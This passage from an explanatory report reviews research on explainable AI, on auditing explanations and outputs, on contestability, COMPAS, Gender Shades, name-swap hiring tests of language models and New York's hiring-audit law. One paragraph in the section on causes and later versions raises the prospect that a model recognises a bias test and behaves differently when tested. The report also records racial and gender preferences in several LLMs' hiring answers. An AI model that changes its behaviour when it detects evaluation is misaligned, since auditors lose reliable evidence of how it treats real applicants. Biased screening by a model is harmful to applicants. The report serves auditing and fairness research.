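Here $L$ is a limit on the model's steepness. Without such a limit, the effect could be confined to a range too narrow to find by sampling. With $L = 1$, feature changes of up to 5%, and an output threshold of 1%, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark on an X-ray, the paper puts the number at roughly 20,000. A bank can easily run that many queries on its own software, but a refused applicant usually can't send even two.

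### When an explanation carries information

Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "The model refused you because your score was below the cut-off", is useless if the applicant already knew it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what its recipient knows about the model.

They start with a class of models that could have produced the decision, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Once the recipient sees the output for her case, only the models that give that output remain possible. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation rules out more models and leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. But ruling out a few odd models is no great help if those remaining can still do almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore call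 an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less flexible:

$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. To calculate it, one draws $n$ cases $x_i$ at random, gives each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, finds the model in the set that matches the labels best, and averages over many draws:

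$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$

If the model is linear, the gradient and the output together determine it completely, so the explanation is as informative as possible. If the model could be any smooth function, the gradient tells the recipient nothing useful. Someone could take a model with a different gradient and bend it in a tiny area around the applicant until the gradient matched, without changing the output for anyone else in a given sample. The results for other methods follow a similar pattern:

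| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | | The model is a tree of any depth |
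| Counterfactual that names some case with a different outcome | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the function's steepness is limited and the recipient learns the new score |
| Counterfactual that names the nearest such case | | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same outcome for every applicant it covers, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different outcome. Ordinary counterfactual software can't guarantee this, because it searches for a nearby case and may miss a nearer one.

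The definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole, which a refused applicant may not care about. She can still learn from an ordinary counterfactual that one particular change would have got her the loan, though not whether a slightly different change would have worked too. The result is therefore more of a problem for auditors who rely on explanations than for people seeking recourse. The definition also gives only a yes or no, so it can't show how much a SHAP explanation reveals about a tree with, say, ten levels.

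Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current methods being appropriate under the EU's AI Act unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar cases. This is a legal opinion from computer scientists, but the Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view of opaque models under the GDPR in its draft.

### Checking a provider's explanations

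A provider's assurance that an explanation is accurate helps only if the recipient trusts the provider or can check the explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who has only a random collection of cases, with the model's decisions and the provider's explanations. The auditor can also be a group of users who pool what they received.

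They treat each explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ together with a region $R_x$ around the case in which the rule should match the model $f$. An anchor fits this description directly, and LIME fits it roughly. SHAP doesn't, because it defines no region. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$L(x) = \Pr\left[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\right]$

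The auditor sets an acceptable error and wants to know how many of the provider's explanations exceed it. She needs to see other people who fall in the same regions, and smaller regions require her to collect more cases. With many features, the regions become tiny. Suppose a region contains only the half of the population closest to the applicant on each of 20 unrelated features. Only one person in $2^{20}$, or about a million, falls in that region, so the auditor would have to collect around a million cases to find one neighbour for this applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no analysis of the same data avoids the problem, and conclude that groups of users, such as those coordinated by a charity, could never audit explanations of typical modern models in this way.

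The result depends on the auditor receiving random cases. An auditor who could choose the inputs might test a person's explanation by submitting many applications close to hers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model. Even then, a low error rate would not by itself make the explanations trustworthy, because an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead.

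### When the provider wants to mislead

An employer accused of discrimination has an interest in explanations that mention experience and skills but not sex, and it controls the model, the explanation software and its settings. A provider can make a biased model yield innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, a practice researchers call fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, cites several studies that have shown this.

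A provider may not even need to falsify anything. The bank in the previous section could truthfully attribute 0, −15 or −30 points to the same late payments, depending on the reference input, and it is free to choose the number that suits it best.

A misleading explanation wastes some of a developer's time when she is looking for faults in her own model, but she can test any suspicion by querying the model. A recipient whose interests oppose the provider's cannot run such tests, and the explanation is in effect a statement by the other party. It may still be useful, because a specific false statement can later count against the provider. But a court or regulator that wants to know whether a model discriminates needs evidence that the provider did not select.

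### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, calling on people to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong for some cases, and the recipient can't tell which. She recommends using readable models instead. Her favourite example is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, which predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS.

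Whether a readable model is less accurate than a complex one depends on the data. Krishna and colleagues note that neural networks and other complex models often do better than simple ones, which is the usual objection to readable models. For tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as credit or court records, the gap is often small or absent. In photographs and free text, a single pixel or word means little by itself, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can recognise birds in photographs.

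Rudin also points out that many different models often predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set of good models is large, she argues, it probably includes a readable one. That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it. The effect also limits what any explanation can establish. In the previous section's example, the applicants with low debt were exactly the ones who owned their homes, so the bank could replace "low debt" with "home ownership" in its formula and give all its past applicants the same scores. Faithful explanations of the two formulas would give different reasons for the same refusal, and neither would show whether low debt or home ownership makes people repay. Refused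 applicants may be able to use such differences to challenge a decision.

The theory of informative explanations partly supports Rudin. If post-hoc explanations are informative only for fairly simple models, they are least useful for the complex models that people most want to explain. But a model can be simple in this sense and still be unreadable. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only gradually, and no one could read those as a formula.

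### A language model built to be readable

Madsen and colleagues have tried to extend the approach to large language models with Steerling-8B, the model from the first section that has a built-in layer of concepts. One of its developers is Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks. To train the layer, the developers needed text labelled with concepts, so they built a program that labelled over a trillion tokens.

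The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores each possible next token. In simplified form, it writes the network's internal state $h$ as a sum of concept directions $e_k$, each multiplied by its strength $c_k$, plus a remainder $r$ with no human-readable name. Because the final score is $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, it splits into exact parts:

$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\, e_k^\top W_y + r^\top W_y$

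If the model rejected a job application, a reader could look up how much a concept such as "employment gap" had added to the score of the word "reject". The developers can test the explanation by strengthening or weakening a concept and seeing how the output changes. The model also has a better reference input than most models do, because its training regularly includes text with some tokens masked. A missing word is therefore a normal input for it, whereas a blacked-out pixel is often unlike anything in an image network's training data.

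The concept layer's drawbacks seem modest. It accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and it caused a small loss of performance that did not grow as training computation increased a thousandfold. Guide Labs, which developed the model, also reports that larger models sent more of each prediction through the concepts and less through the remainder. If these results hold for much larger models, they would seriously weaken the accuracy objection. But Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results, and its evidence relies partly on measures of readability that it defined itself.

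The exact sum also covers only the last step. It would show that "employment gap" counted towards the rejection, but not how the many earlier layers derived that concept from the words of a CV. Some of the score may come from the unnamed remainder, which a reader can measure but not interpret.

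## Do explanations help people catch or contest a wrong decision?

Even an explanation that faithfully describes a model may not help people catch or contest a wrong decision. A doctor using a diagnostic model needs to notice a wrong prediction before she acts on it, while a refused loan applicant has to persuade the bank to change a decision it has already made.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

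*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from bad predictions by deliberately giving them some. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

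Six of the descriptions came with predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from a systematically biased one that might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see both predictions and explanations and 231 to see only predictions. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

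| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for biased predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive reader could have noticed the problem. But the explanations recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. These were written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients but might also have less time.

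### Why explanations can make people less careful

Earlier experiments, mostly with lay people, also gave reason to doubt that explanations help people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

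*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. When people had to solve difficult mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance if they made the model's answer much easier to check. Following a marked route through a maze takes less effort than finding one. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't save a doctor that effort, because she still has to make the diagnosis herself to check the model's. This may be why the heat maps helped the clinicians so little.

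### Other medical studies

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

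*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar result for insulin doses, with a slight improvement that was not significant. But only eight clinicians took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people trust it more will improve their accuracy. Studies that measure trust itself have the same problem, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is right. In another of the review's eight studies, 118 people without medical expertise saw heat maps from LIME, heat maps from a second method, or counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to look for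 the model to classify it differently. The counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Language models can give their reasons in prose, which might be easier to check than a heat map. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most studies of doctors and language models have focused on whether the diagnoses are correct and neglected the effect of the explanations.

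### What counts as a wrong decision

An applicant who contests a refusal rather than seeking recourse claims that the bank should have approved her as she is. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that researchers have developed many tools for recourse but few for contestability, partly because nobody had defined contestability precisely enough.

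Their definitions hold the bank to its own standards. Let $Y = 1$ if the applicant would repay and $0$ if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if the bank approves her exactly when $Y = 1$. The bank can't observe this in advance, so it has to rely on her features $x$ and accept some risk. A decision is epistemically correct if the bank approves her exactly when

$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x) > \tau$

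where $\tau$ is the probability of repayment that the bank requires. In practice the bank uses a model's estimate of that probability and whatever features it has on file. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate is off, because the file is wrong, or because the applicant is an exception among people with her features.

These definitions don't cover whether the bank's standards are acceptable. A discriminatory rule could still produce "correct" decisions, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical challenges to the literature on fairness.

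### An error nearby is not an error in the decision

A strange counterfactual explanation can show that a model has made a mistake without showing which decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, and a difference of 38 should hardly matter, so the model must be wrong somewhere. The mistake could be refusing the smaller loan or approving the larger one.

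The tree was also a poor model overall. It got about 68% of the test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right. That is a good reason to stop using it, but it doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid.

An artificial example makes the point exactly. Suppose each applicant has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which happens to equal her true probability of repaying. The bank requires more than 0.5, but its model estimates the probability as

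$\hat{p}(x) = 2x \text{ if } x < 0.5, \qquad \hat{p}(x) = 2 - 2x \text{ otherwise}$

An applicant with $x = 0.2$ gets an estimate of 0.4, and the bank refuses her. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with $x = 0.26$, for which the estimate is 0.52. (The paper uses 0.25, which gives exactly 0.5 and would still mean a refusal.) She objects that someone so similar to her should get the same decision, and she is right. But the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so the bank was right to refuse her, and the error she has found is that it would wrongly lend to someone with $x = 0.26$.

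A LIME explanation can show even less. For an applicant with $x = 0.6$, LIME would show that the score falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability rises. The model's estimates are wrong, but all applicants with $x$ between 0.5 and 0.7 correctly get loans.

Both examples assume that the applicant's intuition is sound, but it is often wrong. Lenders have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can come from unstable self-employment.

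The argument shows that an odd explanation isn't enough to overturn a decision, but it can still be a reason to look again. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should reverse the decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person has evidence that should trigger a review. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 more can probably contest the decision.

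### Evidence that justifies reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should change the bank's mind: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong input data, and relevant facts that the model left out.

Equally good models can conflict because of the Rashomon effect. Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times, varying only choices that are as defensible as the original ones, such as the random numbers used at the start. Seventy of the models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. The probability that a model from this process is wrong about her is therefore at least

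$\min(0.7,\ 0.3) = 0.3$

This is probably weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The 30% is how often the training process goes wrong for her, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If she is a bad risk, the mistaken models are the ones that approve her. Still, the split shows that the refusal depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review it. Even if all 100 models had refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, because the models were trained on the same data and may share its faults.

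Wrong input data is a much simpler ground for contesting a decision. The job applicant in the first section would have been invited if the software had not missed a page of her CV. If she can prove what was on the page and have the model score the corrected record, the employer can defend the rejection only by admitting that its model is unreliable. To do this, she needs to see her data and test a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. Bank files can also contain errors, such as an outdated job, a duplicate entry in the credit history, or a court judgment against someone with the same name.

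The remaining kind of evidence is information the model didn't have. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she might have handwritten notes and a version history that show her writing it. The accusation may have been reasonable given the software's inputs but wrong given all the evidence now available.

The paper claims to prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are exact. The proof works when the probability required for approval is 50%, but not in general. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who are more than 90% likely to repay, and all its applicants look 91% likely to. It approves everyone, and 9% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups, one 99% likely to repay and the other 83%. The bank now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid,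 and the share of wrong decisions rises to about 42%. The bank is still better off by its own standard, since a 90% requirement implies that a default is nine times as bad as a lost customer.

An applicant still has a strong case under the bank's rule if her own evidence lifts her above the cut-off. But it is hard to show that it does, because the bank usually has no model that includes the new facts. She therefore has to negotiate. For some wrong refusals there is no evidence to find, as with an applicant who would repay only because she later wins the lottery.

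All this would cost decision-makers money, because they would have to train extra models and read what people submit. What-if access could also expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. They add that the GDPR arguably gives people rights to this evidence already. That interpretation goes well beyond anything the EU Court of Justice has required so far, particularly for the extra models.

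### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but for a different reason. A person seeking recourse needs a counterfactual about something she can change, such as her savings. To contest a decision, she more often needs one about something that should not have counted, such as her race or sex, so a single explanation rarely serves both purposes.

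Discrimination is harder to detect when it depends on a combination of features. It may be that a rejected applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Ruling out discrimination requires checking every combination of changes, and ten yes/no features can be changed in 1,023 ways.

Even the right counterfactual may not help someone who lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He is told that the model would not have done so if he ate meat or dairy. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is sensible in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. To see that the prediction probably doesn't apply to him, he has to know how diet, iron, anaemia and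 his own condition are connected. In another invented case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual about the ratio would expose the error, but she might receive one about something else, and it would be easier to show her the file.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask the model several counterfactual questions of their own. An applicant who suspects that a personality test cost her the job could ask about the test, and the employer could not steer her towards a less embarrassing explanation. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with unlimited access might reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They therefore suggest giving applicants a summary of the features that matter most on average, and a case worker who can help them decide what to ask.

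This is close to what-if access, and it would keep the decision-maker from choosing the explanation. Cost would remain a problem, mostly because of the case workers. Neither paper tested its proposal on real applicants, so it is unclear how many errors people would find with, say, five questions.

### What legal experts made of real explanations

Lawyers who advise on automated decisions might get more out of explanations than applicants do. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about 30 experts on the GDPR and AI for *The explanation dialogues*. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

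The experts played a bank's legal consultant. The bank used a model that was 81.5% accurate to refuse risky customers. Each expert saw a SHAP summary of the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for an individual refusal: SHAP attributions, a table of counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. They assessed these explanations for two customers, one whom the bank had refused correctly and one whom it had refused by mistake.

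The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let the customer exercise her rights.

The nine participants' answers differed little between the correct refusal and the mistaken one, so the researchers combined them. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were about the quality of the explanations, not finding the mistake. But it fits the argument that such explanations describe right and wrong decisions in much the same way.

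### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues have tried to rank explanation methods by how well they could support the duties in the AI Act. They gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and a legal expert among them worked out which properties each provision requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, the score is the average of three parts:

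- Faithfulness: whether the explanation includes only features that matter and leaves none of them out.
- Robustness: mainly whether similar cases get similar explanations, with half as much weight on resistance to manipulation.
- Simplicity: whether the explanation is short.

Dividing the marks by 5 and applying the formula gives these results for some of the methods, including RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build if-then rules:

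| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the technical documentation that developers must prepare (0.76) and for the instructions and human oversight that the Act requires (0.84). The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2.

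That check did not vary the marks themselves, which are the weakest part of the method. The researchers took the first set from ChatGPT, then revised every mark after reading the literature. They describe the scores as a guide for choosing between methods, not as proof of compliance. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are especially doubtful, because one version of SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, as with home ownership in the earlier loan example.

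The seven scored properties also don't measure the legal experts' main concern, which was whether a person could use the explanation to discover that the decision was wrong.

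## What can an audit of outputs show without opening the model?

An auditor can compare many outputs instead of explaining single decisions. Using only records of past decisions, the auditor can compare how often a system selects people from different groups. With black-box access, the auditor can also submit pairs of inputs that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the outputs.

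### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a hiring system selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men. The women's impact ratio, which compares their selection rate with the men's, is

$\frac{200/1000}{300/1000} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the federal agency for equal employment calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

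If the system selects 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio is also 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. About 72% of random draws of ten names from these 40 people would be at least as uneven as four to six. In the larger example, a random draw of 500 people would produce a gap of 100 less than once in a million times. An auditor who reports only the ratio leaves out how likely the gap is to arise by chance.

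A system can also pass the rule despite a large gap in rejection rates. If 72% of women and 90% of men get through, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but women are rejected almost three times as often as men.

### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. In 2016 ProPublica checked this for COMPAS, the risk program in the Loomis case, without any access to the software. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that a public records request produced the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the scores from before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. They treated every score above "low" as a flag. Their main results cover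 7,214 defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged among those who did not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those who reoffended (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), rejected that conclusion in *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, which means that the people it flagged were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. The last row of ProPublica's table supports this claim.

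Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 60% of those flagged reoffend and the program misses 40% of reoffenders. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so there are 500 reoffenders and the program flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40%. In the second group the base rate is 25%, so the program flags 150 of the 250 reoffenders and 100 of the 750 others, a false-positive rate of 13%. Someone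 who won't reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If, as before, 60% of flags are correct and the program misses 40% of the people who reoffend, the equation gives false-positive rates of 42% and 26%. Much of the gap that ProPublica found could therefore come from the difference in base rates. Moving the cut-off would not remove the gap, because a program with predictive parity can't have equal error rates in groups with different base rates unless its flags are never wrong.

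So ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. They disagreed about which comparison matters, and statistics can't settle that. A judge has reason to want a score that means the same for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about the chance of being flagged anyway. Chouldechova shows the consequences if flagged people receive harsher penalties. If a flag added a year to every sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not.

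Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, because nobody can observe it directly. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, every figure in the table is distorted. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in how ProPublica had put together its two-year data. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but the equation doesn't depend on them.

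### Gender Shades

Errors are easier to count when the auditor knows the right answers. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

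Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the original audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, were also tested. Amazon misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%. Public criticism probably pushed the original three companies to act, and the auditors didn't need to know what in the models had caused the errors.

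### Changing one detail

When a system selects fewer women than men, the reason may be that the women who applied had less experience. An auditor can rule this out by submitting matched inputs, which are identical except for the applicant's gender. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested software. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names.

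Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

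Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether it could be chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, in which $b$ and $c$ are the two counts:

$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$

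Without any real preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured black names, by up to 3 points, even after a correction for the number of tests. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in the case of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But the older generation consists of a single model, which did little screening because it answered "yes" for 91% of candidates.

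Nearly all of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's callback rates imply an impact ratio of about 0.98 for black-named candidates. The only ratio below the rule's 0.8 threshold is about 0.79, for men under Claude 3 Haiku.

A system can also pass a matched test and fail on its impact ratio. The formula used by the employer in the first section subtracts a tenth of a point for each month out of work. Two candidates with the same gap get the same score whatever their names. But if women among the actual applicants have longer gaps, because more of them have cared for children, the formula will still reject women at a higher rate. A matched test can't detect this because it holds the gap constant.

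### Causes, untested cases and later versions

A matched test can show that changing the name changed the answer, but not why the model reacts to names. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to train biases out of their models first overshot and then improved. Their results fit this explanation, but other changes between the models might also account for them.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names are also imperfect signals, because they suggest social class as well as race. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again varying the names. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other names showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

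To find out how much they could conclude from such a result, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. It recovered a disparity of 0.5 almost fully, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.05 or 0.1 from zero. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for one group. Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough data to rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending or triage, so a bias of that size could exist in those two areas even though they found none.

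Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could therefore mistake the effect of order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded their instructions, applications with black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names had been attached to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was about 0.01.

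Auditors also have to disguise their tests. When the four candidates were identical apart from their names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a test that finds no bias is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

Finally, a result applies only to the version the auditor tested. Among OpenAI's models, the gap in Gao and colleagues' experiment went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of black names in 2024, and was close to zero in 2026. If a supplier replaces the model after the audit, the employer may be using a system that nobody has checked.

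### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain tools every year and to publish a summary, including the impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

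The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets one of these conditions. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it.

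Local Law 144 also sets no minimum for the impact ratio. The law lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the report might help someone sue under other discrimination laws. Employers therefore have a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Illinois civil rights law, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

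Gerchick and colleagues collected all the New York audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But the figures often show little about the employer that published them. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and several companies appeared to have published results from the same analysis. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which can't show anything about the tool.

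Even accurate audit figures may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. For software that scores applicants, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 46 of 100 women and 54 of 100 men do, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 6 of them are women, the ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is 6/14, or 0.43.

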